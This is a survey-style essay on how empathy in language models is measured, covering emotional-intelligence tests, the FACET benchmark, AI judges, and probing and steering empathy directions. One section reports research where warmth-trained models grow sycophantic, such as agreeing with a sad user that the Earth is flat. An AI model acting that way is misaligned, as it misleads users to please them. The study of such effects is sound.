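|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a difficult situation | 78 | 52 |
| STEU | Say what someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 78 | 60 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | 85 | 67 |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts for managing one's own emotions | 86 | 56 |
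| GECo Management | Respond to someone else's emotions at work | 75 | 45 |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and people 56%. Models had also outscored people in earlier studies. In 2023, GPT-3.5 did better than the general population on a test of emotional awareness, and *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result for judgements about social situations.

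The human figures come from the original validation studies, whose participants were mostly university students. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the same tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 adults online, who averaged 62%. The models' lead over this group is smaller, but most of it remains. Memorised answers could also explain the lead, since complete item lists for three of the tests are public. However, the models led by 30 points on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright, and by only 18 on two of the public tests. Some of the copyrighted items may have leaked, but memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

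A high score on these tests shows that a model's answers agree with what psychologists believe about emotions. Experts chose the correct answers for STEM, while the keys for the other tests come mainly from psychological theory. In GECo Management, for instance, a theory of conflict management determines when a person should compromise, give way or avoid the issue. A model trained on a great deal of psychology may well match psychologists' views more closely than an undergraduate does. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) add in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that people often disagree about which emotion a text expresses, so a "wrong" answer may be a reasonable reading that the key leaves out.

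Schlegel and colleagues also had GPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which is arguably harder than answering them because the writer has to invent a situation in which one option is better than the rest. Raters found 88% of the new scenarios not especially similar to any original. On average, people scored almost the same on the new tests (63%) as on the old ones (62%), but some tests differed widely. The new STEM was far too easy, with people scoring 93% against 69% on the original, and the new GEMOK-Blends was much harder, at 47% against 68%. GPT-4 had also just worked through the originals, and the researchers had given it the answers to the questions it missed. GPT-4 could evidently write plausible emotional situations, but a psychologist would still need to test them on people before using them.

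Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' responses are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions, which they count as cognitive empathy. They don't claim the tests measure affective empathy. They suggest that models could be more dependable than people in practice, because a model can perform at its best every time, while people who know how to comfort a friend may be too tired or upset to do it well. This assumes that a model applies the knowledge it shows on a test when it is in a conversation.

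### Rating the empathy in a reply

To score free text, raters need to agree on what counts as empathy. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma et al., 2020) presents EPITOME, a scheme developed with clinical psychologists that several later studies have adopted. Raters score three things a supportive reply can do, giving each a 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong.

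Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is a weak one because it only hints at an emotion, whereas "I feel sorry for you" names one. Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the other person is going through. In *Can AI Relate* (2024), a study of AI replies to people seeking mental health support, clinicians were instructed to class "I understand how you feel" as weak and "This must be terrifying" as strong, because only the second names the feeling. Explorations ask about feelings or experiences that the person has not mentioned. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) gives the example "Are you feeling alone right now?"

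In its first reply to the dog's owner, the model wrote that it was so sorry and that the house must feel wrong without him. On EPITOME, this reply would probably score 2 for emotional reaction and 2 for interpretation, but 0 for exploration, because it contains no questions. Whether that is a fault depends on what the owner wanted. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) leaves out explorations when it adapts EPITOME to single questions from patients, on the grounds that a clinician must first decide whether the message calls for an emotional response. For example, someone who asks about the safe dose of a painkiller may only want the number.

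EPITOME scores what a reply communicates, so a reply can score well by using the right phrases. A human rater would notice if the phrases didn't suit the message, but an automated scorer might not detect this. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that models trained to predict empathy scores tend to ignore what the first speaker said. Such a model could give full marks to a reply that offers condolences for a minor problem, such as a phone that has stopped working.

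People often rate AI replies highly. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on a public forum with physicians' answers, and evaluators rated ChatGPT's significantly higher for both quality and empathy. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht reported in 2025 that third-party evaluators perceived AI as more compassionate than expert humans. These studies tested older models, but newer ones are unlikely to write sympathetic replies less fluently. The comparison with people is harder to interpret, because doctors who answer strangers on a forum may not be trying to express much empathy. Their answers there may show much less empathy than they can express to a patient in person.

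Ratings also depend on what people believe about the writer. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in 2023 that priming people's beliefs about an AI system could increase the empathy they perceived in it, so a label saying "written by AI" could plausibly lower ratings of the same text. Someone who values a condolence partly because another person took the time to write it has a good reason to value it less if it has that label. Ratings made without the label are better for comparing texts, but they are a poor guide to how a chatbot's users will react, since most of them know they are talking to a machine.

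An outside rater's judgement of a reply also differs from the recipient's experience of it. A rater assessing a condolence for a dog's death is not grieving the dog, may have read dozens of condolences that afternoon, and can't know that the owner hates being told that grief takes time. Only the owner can say whether the reply made them feel understood. But the owner's answer is weak evidence about the model's abilities, since even a stock condolence can comfort, and it is no evidence about the vet.

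### The same models in tests and in dialogue

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that do well on scored items also write better replies. They gave nine models their benchmark, FACET (Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test), which has 480 items in both Chinese and English.

Of these items, 300 have scored answers. In some, the model must identify an open or hidden emotion from a list of 62. In one hidden-emotion item, Mary catches her husband deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. When he brushes her off, she says that he and the ex are chatting so happily that perhaps she should stay out of the way. Her words sound accommodating, but the correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger. In other items, the model must predict someone's emotion from their situation, choose the best response to a social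 dilemma, or rate suicide risk on a five-level scale.

For the remaining items, the models reply to a user who describes a problem, and a judge compares the replies in pairs. There are separate comparisons for matching the user's mood, showing understanding, helping the user explore a feeling, helping them cope with it, and sounding natural. An Elo score then summarises the wins and losses. In the original chess version, a player with rating *R*<sub>A</sub> should score, on average, the following share of the points against a player with rating *R*<sub>B</sub>:

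*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. The table shows FACET's main results.

| Model | Scored items, Chinese (%) | Scored items, English (%) | Hidden emotions, English (%) | Dialogue, Chinese (Elo) | Dialogue, English (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3 | 57.4 | 38.3 | 1,088 | 1,041 |
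| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 53.8 | 31.9 | 825 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6 | 53.4 | 33.3 | 994 | 1,079 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 975 | 1,089 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 1,054 | 1,164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2 | 49.7 | 30.8 | 1,252 | 1,080 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 46.9 | 23.3 | 1,214 | 1,263 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.1 | 39.8 | 24.2 | 996 | 891 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7 | 43.7 | 24.7 | 997 | 1,150 |

GPT-5 came second on the Chinese scored items but last in Chinese dialogue. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the worst of the nine models at recognising hidden emotions in English but the best in English dialogue. Across the nine, the rank correlation between scored items and dialogue is about −0.3 in each language. With so few models, this is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship, but it doesn't support using one measure in place of the other. Newer models have since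 replaced all nine, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

Lv and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who cooked an anniversary dinner and whose husband came home late without a present. He had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. The reply from Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, pointed out that he could remember a colleague's occasion but forgot hers. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication techniques and a menu of options. Advice isn't always a weakness, though. GPT-5 ranked second of nine models in English at helping users cope with their emotions, but last at matching their mood and sounding natural.

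The low percentages on the scored items look worse than they are. FACET's list of 62 emotions includes grievance, resentment, dissatisfaction, aversion, annoyance and frustration, and a model gets no credit for choosing an emotion close to the right one. When a junior employee responds to vague criticism by asking whether his senior colleague has any specific suggestions, most models chose "grievance", but the correct answer in the key is "aversion/dissatisfaction". Many people might hesitate over that choice too, though Lv and colleagues interpret the error as a failure to distinguish resistance from hurt. In another item, a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything suspicious about the groom, who misbehaved at his bachelor party. The correct answer in the key is that he should advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts, and suggesting that she talk to the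 groom is scored as wrong.

All nine models, including those from American companies, also did worse on hidden emotions in English than in Chinese. The researchers chose the emotion labels for their relevance to Chinese, and some of the hints may have become harder to recognise in English, even though the researchers checked the translations. The lower English scores could therefore reflect the test items as well as the models.

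The models differed most in how well they judged the severity of suicide risk. Gemini scored 77.2% in Chinese and GLM-4.5 only 33.9%. Most models tended to overestimate the danger. Several assigned an elevated risk to a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday, apparently because of isolated negative phrases. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but it could drive away someone who only wanted to complain about their job.

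### Who judged the dialogue

Lv and colleagues argue that success in emotional conversation depends on how the person receiving the reply perceives it. However, no such person took part in the main comparison. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models being compared.

The researchers chose it by comparing several models' verdicts with those of three psychological experts on 75 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

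κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Gemini reached 0.641 overall, slightly below GPT-5's 0.665, but it was more consistent across the five skills. It was also the best at judging naturalness, with a kappa of 0.570, although this was its weakest area. To reduce bias, the researchers hid the models' names and ran each comparison in both orders. Gemini doesn't seem to have simply favoured its own replies, since it ranked its English ones last at helping users cope.

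The scoring rules may have affected the ranking more than any favouritism by the judge. The judge had instructions to penalise lists and information overload when rating naturalness, and an English reply of more than 300 words needed a clear advantage just to tie. Lv and colleagues had also chosen Gemini partly because it was good at spotting replies that were "correct but formulaic". A model that answers distress with a long, structured list of suggestions would do badly under these rules. The rules are reasonable, since few people in distress want bullet points, but another panel might give more weight to useful advice and rank GPT-5 higher.

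Gaps between FACET's ratings can't be converted into odds with the formula used for chess ratings, because FACET uses a related system called TrueSkill and gives decisive wins more weight. In English, GPT-5 is rated 314 points below Kimi K2. Under the chess formula, that gap should give GPT-5 about 14% of the points, but it won 1.4% of the comparisons that weren't draws.

### The charge of "stochastic empathy"

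Lv and colleagues suggest that their results may be explained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards chat models during training for the kinds of reply people prefer. They think this may produce "stochastic empathy", a statistical imitation of emotional language in place of real reasoning about emotions. As evidence, they point to stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel", which were more common in replies that the judge rated poorly.

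FACET supports the claim that recognising emotions and responding to them are separate skills in these models. It can't show that this stage of training caused the separation, because it compares nine finished products that differ in size, data and much else. A proper test would compare a single model before and after that stage.

The outputs also don't show that imitation has replaced reasoning. GPT-5 doesn't fit that description well, because it did well on the items that require reasoning and badly on delivery. Kimi K2 seems to fit better, because its replies were attractive but it recognised hidden emotions poorly. However, it also had the highest English score of the nine models on social dilemmas. A simpler explanation for both results would be that the companies gave their models different default styles and the judge preferred some of them. Researchers could easily check this by asking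 GPT-5 to answer briefly, without lists, as a friend would. If its rating rose sharply, the problem would be mostly its default style, and its understanding of emotions might be fine. Even then, researchers could not tell from the replies alone how the model arrived at them.

### Warmth and accuracy

A warm reply can also be inaccurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making models warmer causes them to make more mistakes. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation but the same factual content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, and human raters confirmed that the trained models came across as warmer.

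The researchers tested the models before and after warmth training on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. When the user expressed sadness, the average increase was 11.9 points. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

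This tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs is called sycophancy, and Sofroniew and colleagues report a related effect when they steer Claude with an emotion vector for "loving". Ibrahim and colleagues included validating language in their definition of warmth, so some increase in agreement is perhaps unsurprising. But the warm models also made more mistakes on questions where the user expressed no feeling or belief.

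Further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 6.99 points. Four of the five warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who relied on those tests and on ratings of warmth would have seen warmer replies and almost no loss in performance.

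The size of the effect may be different in commercial chatbots, because the models tested are now old and companies use more elaborate training. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer would reduce its accuracy. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

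An honest reply to the dog's owner might say that an hour could have mattered, that nobody can be sure, and that they acted on what they knew at the time. This may comfort them less than hearing that the hour would have made no difference. Both replies could score the same on EPITOME, because none of its three scales measures whether a reply is true.

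## Reading empathy from activations and changing it there

A developer could use a probe to check, without a panel of raters, whether a model is responding to a user's distress, and might make a cold model warmer by adding the right direction to its activations. Monitoring only requires a direction along which empathic and unempathic texts differ, while steering requires one that later layers respond to in the intended way. In small open models, researchers have fairly easily found directions that separate the texts, but they have had much more difficulty using those directions to make replies more empathic and measuring whether the replies have changed.

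### A probe for putting people before tasks

Cadile studied "empathy-in-action", the willingness to meet someone's need even at the expense of the requested goal. In one of five scenarios, the model is supposed to collect coins and comes across someone being harassed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of responses. They were instructed to put compassion above efficiency in one response of each pair and to treat everything in the scenario as "variables to be optimized" in the other.

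Cadile ran the texts through Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that its makers had trained to drop its safety restrictions. In each model, 35 pairs supplied a mean-difference direction and the other 15 tested it. The score was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen empathic text has a higher projection than a randomly chosen unempathic one:

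AUROC = *P*(*s*<sub>empathic</sub> > *s*<sub>unempathic</sub>)

Random guessing would score 0.5. With 15 texts of each kind, there are 225 comparisons. At their best layers, Phi-3 and Qwen scored 1.000, with all comparisons correct, and Dolphin scored 0.996, with 224 correct.

These scores are less impressive because the same opposed instructions produced both the training and test texts. Cadile also tested the Phi-3 probe on 12 replies written by Phi-3, which people had scored 0, 1 or 2 for empathy. The correlation between the probe's scores and the human scores was 0.71. With only 12 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.91, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong.

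The Qwen and Dolphin probes did badly on the same 12 replies. Their scores correlated at −0.06 and 0.18 with the Phi-3 probe's, and they told empathic from unempathic replies with 41.7% and 58.3% accuracy. They may have picked up something about the training texts that didn't carry over to Phi-3's replies. This seems more likely than Cadile's explanation, which is that each model represents empathy in its own coordinates, so a direction from one model means nothing in another. A Qwen direction has 3,584 numbers and a Phi-3 activation has 3,072, so their dot product can't be computed. Each probe must therefore have been applied to its own model's activations, and differences in coordinates between models wouldn't explain the poor results.

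All 12 projections from the Phi-3 probe were negative, which Cadile takes as evidence that the probe measures the "absence of task focus". Negative values alone can't show this, because activations share a large component that can shift every projection up or down together, so zero has no special meaning on this scale. The interpretation is still plausible because half of the texts Cadile used were about optimising a task, and a direction that tracked only task focus would separate the two halves perfectly. Such a direction would also give a high score to a reply that ignored both the coins and the victim.

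### Ruling out surface cues

Cadile compared the probe with 100 random directions in Phi-3. The random directions had an average AUROC of 0.50, and only about 5% scored above 0.857. This comparison shows that the probe's perfect score wasn't luck, but not what the probe measures. Any direction fitted to separate the two groups should score higher than a random one, including a direction that responded only to the word "objective".

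The random directions' AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.24, whereas it would be about 0.11 if the two groups of 15 texts didn't differ. The larger spread suggests that the groups differed along many directions, as they would if their vocabulary, tone and structure all differed.

Cadile also removed 41 words such as "empathy" and "compassion" from the test texts, and the AUROC stayed at 1.0. So the probe doesn't depend on those words. But the efficiency-minded texts presumably still contained their own giveaway words, and both groups kept their original style.

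A stronger check is to train an ordinary classifier on the text alone and see whether the probe does better. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of sentences on environmental, social and governance topics, the best probe identified the social ones with 92.2% accuracy. A classifier that used only an embedding, a numerical summary of the text, reached 92.5%, so the probe's accuracy was no evidence that it detected anything beyond what a classifier could learn from the text.

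Probes sometimes pass such a test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that identify which capabilities a user's query needs. The probes got all three labels right on 60% of 220 queries with misleading surface cues, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers that used only the text. An equivalent set for empathy would include blunt replies that help the person and gushing replies that ignore them.

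### Control tasks

Another worry is that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this, using probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can only get them right by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

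selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network could learn almost any labels, its high accuracy on the real ones revealed little about the activations.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that random labels reveal only what the probe has learned, since the activations might supply the information needed to match each word to its label. It reports a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.5% on a control task, although other tests suggested the opposite.

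Researchers have also adapted control tasks to rule out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer if copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. Probes trained on the real labels had higher AUROCs than these controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen. For empathy, one could shuffle labels among replies of similar length to check whether a probe detects more than length.

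A standard control task would not have settled the doubts about Cadile's probe. Control tasks detect memorisation, and a mean-difference direction tested on new texts has little scope to memorise. Words like "objective" are a different problem because the activations do carry information about them. The probe may be detecting that information correctly, in which case it would be a mistake to call it empathy.

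### Steering towards empathy and away from it

Cadile then added the direction to the models' activations while they responded to three of the scenarios. In the coin game, Qwen wrote that its "priority remains task completion" with *α* = −10, and that it could not ignore someone in distress with *α* = +10. The reported success rates were 65.3% for Qwen, 61.7% for Phi-3, and 94.4% for Dolphin when steered towards empathy. When Cadile subtracted the direction from Dolphin's activations, the model produced empty replies, fragments of code and the word "move" over and over.

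Cadile doesn't define success, but each value of *α* seems to count as one success or failure. Qwen's rates for individual scenarios are all multiples of an eighth, and Cadile tried eight non-zero values of *α*. Phi-3's rates are multiples of a tenth, and there were ten values. Half the values push towards empathy and half push away from it, so a rate of 50% could mean that steering worked in only one direction, or that it didn't work at all.

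In a scenario about suicide, Qwen and Phi-3 both had success rates of 50%. Cadile suggests that models may resist steering when the stakes are this high. A simpler explanation is that the unsteered replies here were already highly empathic, so steering could add little empathy.

Cadile also suggests that safety training may have kept Qwen from breaking down as Dolphin did, but acknowledges that the models' designs could explain the difference. Steering strength could also explain it. At layer 12 in Dolphin, the empathic and unempathic averages were 0.99 apart along the direction, so *α* = −10 moved the activations about ten times that distance. At layer 16 in Qwen, the averages were 12.34 apart, so even *α* = −20 moved the activations only 1.6 times that distance. Steering strength can't be the whole explanation, because Dolphin stayed coherent when steered equally strongly towards empathy.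 But attributing the difference to safety training would require steering both models by comparable amounts relative to the distance between their averages.

### Adding the affective direction

Jisun computed a cognitive and an affective empathy direction in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using replies that people had written on an online support forum and that raters had scored with EPITOME. Each direction is the difference between the mean activations for 100 replies with the top score on one EPITOME scale and 100 with the bottom score. The cognitive direction uses the interpretations scale, and the affective direction uses the emotional reactions scale.

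To control for surface cues, Jisun reduced an embedding of each text to a single surface score *t*, which predicted the text's EPITOME label as well as possible. The next step was to subtract from each projection *s* whatever the surface score could predict:

*r* = *s* − (*a* + *bt*)

Here *a* and *b* are the values that give the best prediction, and *r* is what remains. Jisun used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, to measure how far apart the high-scoring and low-scoring texts were. The separations were originally between 1.33 and 2.32, and for *r* they were between 0.67 and 1.10. So the probes detected something beyond the surface score, although a single number can't capture every surface feature of a text. The control applied only to detection, because Jisun steered with the original directions, which still included surface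 features.

Jisun then steered the models on 50 prompts, 40 emotional and 10 neutral, at strengths of up to eight standard deviations of the projection. A classifier trained on EPITOME's labels scored the replies from 0 to 2. Two AI judges, GPT-4o and a model from Moonshot, scored them from 1 to 7.

Before interpreting any result, Jisun ran a positive control to check that these instruments could distinguish unsteered replies to emotional prompts from those to neutral prompts. All of them did so easily on affective empathy. The effect of steering can also be compared with the gap between the two kinds of reply, as the table shows.

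| Model | Affective separation left after surface control (*d*) | Gain from steering (0–2 scale) | Gap between emotional and neutral prompts | Gain as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.02 | 0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

How easily the affective direction could be decoded poorly predicted how well steering with it worked. The direction was easier to decode in Gemma than in Llama, but adding it had less effect in Gemma. Stronger steering in Gemma changed more of the text without raising the affective score any further. In Llama, the score rose only with steering at layer 10, where separation was best before controlling for surface features. Steering at layer 5, where separation was best after that control, hardly changed the replies.

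The effect in Qwen seems specific to the affective direction. Twelve random directions of the same size raised the affective score by only 0.016 on average, and none came close to 0.29. Adding the cognitive direction did not raise the score. GPT-4o's ratings of Qwen also rose, but the Moonshot judge's did not.

It is less certain that the score measures empathy. Jisun used the same EPITOME labels to find the direction and to train the classifier, so both may respond to emotional wording. If steering made Qwen write "heartbreaking" instead of "difficult", the score could rise even if readers noticed no more empathy.

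### Why the flat cognitive result is not a null

When Jisun added the cognitive direction, the cognitive score stayed flat in all three models. Jisun reports this effect as unmeasurable rather than zero, because the instruments did poorly on tests of their sensitivity.

The classifier failed the positive control in Qwen, where its cognitive scores for emotional and neutral prompts were the same. It passed in Llama and Gemma, but the difference between consoling someone and answering a factual question is far larger than anything steering was likely to produce. Jisun therefore wrote 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they described the person's experience. The classifier gave the more understanding reply the higher score in 11 of the 16 pairs, which is not reliably better than chance. It had also never predicted the middle score on 617 test items, so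 in practice it only sorted replies into low and high.

The AI judges were no more helpful. Jisun measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was between 0.70 and 0.84 for affective empathy, but for cognitive empathy it was 0.44 on Gemma's replies, 0.24 on Llama's and −0.02 on Qwen's.

Human experts have similar trouble. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three experts to rate 200 conversations. The experts' median agreement was 0.76 on EPITOME's explorations scale but only 0.29 on interpretations, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Raters can easily spot a question, but they have to make guesses about both people to judge whether a reply communicates understanding.

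Kumar and colleagues also found that AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and much better than ordinary crowdworkers did. On interpretations, an AI judge's agreement with the median expert rating was 0.59. Jisun's judges agreed poorly with one another, possibly because they had to rank replies from a single chatbot. Those replies were probably much more alike than the ones Kumar and colleagues' judges rated for interpretations, which came from various Reddit users. A judge that is reliable on varied replies may still be useless for detecting a small change in one model's style.

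The crowdworkers who produced EPITOME's original labels found strong interpretations in 50% of the conversations, while experts found them in 20%. Any direction or classifier built from the crowdworkers' labels reflects their more generous standard. But in a different set of conversations, crowdworkers' ratings were closer than experts' to those of the people who had asked for support, so the experts' standard may not be the one that matters to a user.

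Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, show that the measured effect of steering can depend heavily on how empathy is scored. They also derived directions from EPITOME's labels, and two of their three models were the same as Jisun's. When they steered Llama with the interpretations direction at their highest dose, the EPITOME classifier's average score for interpretations rose by 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 2. When GPT-5-mini judged the same replies by the same criteria, the average rose by 0.065. The unsteered replies had already averaged 1.875 with GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.46 on the classifier, so GPT-5-mini's scores had almost no room to rise. The classifier mostly gave scores of 0 or 2, so a small change in wording may have counted as a large change in empathy.

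The rise in classifier scores means that Jisun's flat result does not generalize to all cognitive directions in Llama. Ha and colleagues took their test prompts from the forum data used to train the classifier, while Jisun used prompts from another collection, which may explain part of the difference.

Ha and colleagues also couldn't steer one kind of empathy without affecting the others. Steering Llama towards explorations raised that score by 0.57 but lowered emotional reactions by 0.225, perhaps because questions replaced sympathy. Prompts such as "You are a cynical person" greatly changed the models' empathy scores, but only about 3% of the squared change in activations lay along any combination of the three directions, so a model can evidently become less empathic in ways that these directions mostly don't capture.

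### Removing the cognitive direction

Jisun also tried ablation, removing each direction at every layer and every token while the model wrote. In most cases, this had no larger effect than removing random directions. The clearest exception was the cognitive direction in Gemma. Removing it lowered the classifier's cognitive score from 0.31 to 0.11, while the affective score stayed close to the maximum.

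The drop of 0.20 is credible even though the classifier's flat result was not, because an insensitive classifier is much more likely to miss an effect than to show a false one. The drop was also about as large as the gap between emotional and neutral prompts in Gemma, which the classifier had already detected.

Ablation also shortened Gemma's replies from about 100 words to 66, and a shorter reply has less room to show understanding. After Jisun adjusted for length, the gap between GPT-4o's ratings for this ablation and for random ablations shrank from 0.40 to 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The drop in the classifier's score hardly changed, since the classifier reads only the first 64 tokens and extra length gives a reply little advantage. A second version of the adjustment gave a similar estimate of the classifier's drop but fell just short of statistical significance, so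 the evidence is only suggestive.

If the result holds, the direction is necessary for Gemma to express understanding, although adding more of it had no measurable effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medical question answering. Steering along a fixed direction didn't correct the models' errors, but erasing the decodable information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the models had been using it.

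Walsh and Barkett propose treating causal control as a necessary condition for any claim about a mechanism. This is reasonable if "control" includes ablation, but too strict if it means only steering, because a model can depend on information without producing better answers when someone adds more of it.

### Why the human panel could not settle it

Automated scores can't show whether people would notice a difference, so Jisun recruited six volunteers to compare pairs of replies. Eight of the pairs had one steered and one unsteered reply from Qwen. The volunteers preferred the unsteered reply 16 times and the steered one 13 times, and judged them the same 19 times.

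The panel failed its positive control, so this result cannot show that the gain of 0.29 was imperceptible. For the control, Jisun had written eight pairs in which one reply was meant to be clearly warmer and eight in which one was meant to show more understanding. In the judgements where the volunteers chose a reply, they picked the warmer one in 23 of 42 and the more understanding one in 21 of 47, about what guessing would produce. Jisun therefore treats the human effect as unmeasurable with this panel. With a single author and six untrained readers, it is impossible to tell whether the volunteers were careless or the pairs did not differ as intended.

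Most steering studies rely on automated scores rather than human evaluations, according to *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026). One exception, by Jisun's account, is *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025), which reports a positive human evaluation of emotional support after steering at a carefully chosen location in the model. However, the researchers set the steering strength using a classifier that measures positive sentiment, which is a questionable guide to empathy. The most positive reply to someone whose dog has died is unlikely to be the most empathic one.

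### Why readable directions can be weak levers

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a mathematical account of why a direction that detects a concept may fail to produce it. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the next tokens associated with it, such as "sorry" for sympathy. For a small added vector *v*, the change in this probability is approximately

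Δ*P* ≈ σ(*Jv*) × σ(*c*) × corr(*c*, *Jv*)

Here *J* converts a small change in the activation into changes in the score of every possible next token. The list *c* has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation give more weight to tokens that are already likely.

The term σ(*Jv*), called capacity, measures how much the added vector affects the output at all. In four small models, the number of directions to which the output was sensitive was only about 1% of the number of dimensions in the activation space, and these directions changed with the context. A probe can easily find a direction that lies mostly outside this set.

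The term σ(*c*), responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. Because *c* contains only ones and zeros,

σ(*c*) = √(*P*(1 − *P*))

This equals 0.5 when *P* is 0.5, but only about 0.1 when *P* is 0.01 or 0.99. Steering therefore has little effect when sympathetic words are almost certain or almost impossible. This fits Jisun's finding that nearly all the affective gain came from emotional prompts, since sympathetic words are unlikely after a factual question.

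The correlation, which the paper calls alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others. When alignment is negative, adding the direction makes the model express the concept less.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts and found that low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. They then restricted their probes to directions that the output was sensitive to. This improved the median effect of steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. Part of the gap between reading and control may therefore come from how researchers choose directions, and better ways of choosing them could narrow it.

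For some properties, the gap between reading and changing them is already small. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that a direction that tracks the language of a text can also reliably switch the language a model writes in, although the best layer varies between models. Language is much easier to define and measure than empathy, so researchers can be sure when they have changed a model's language.

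### Interpretability illusions

Even a clear pattern in a model's activations can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons (the single numbers in an activation) in an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages it responded most strongly to sentences about historical events, and in novels to sentences about people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a convincing but wrong meaning for the neuron.

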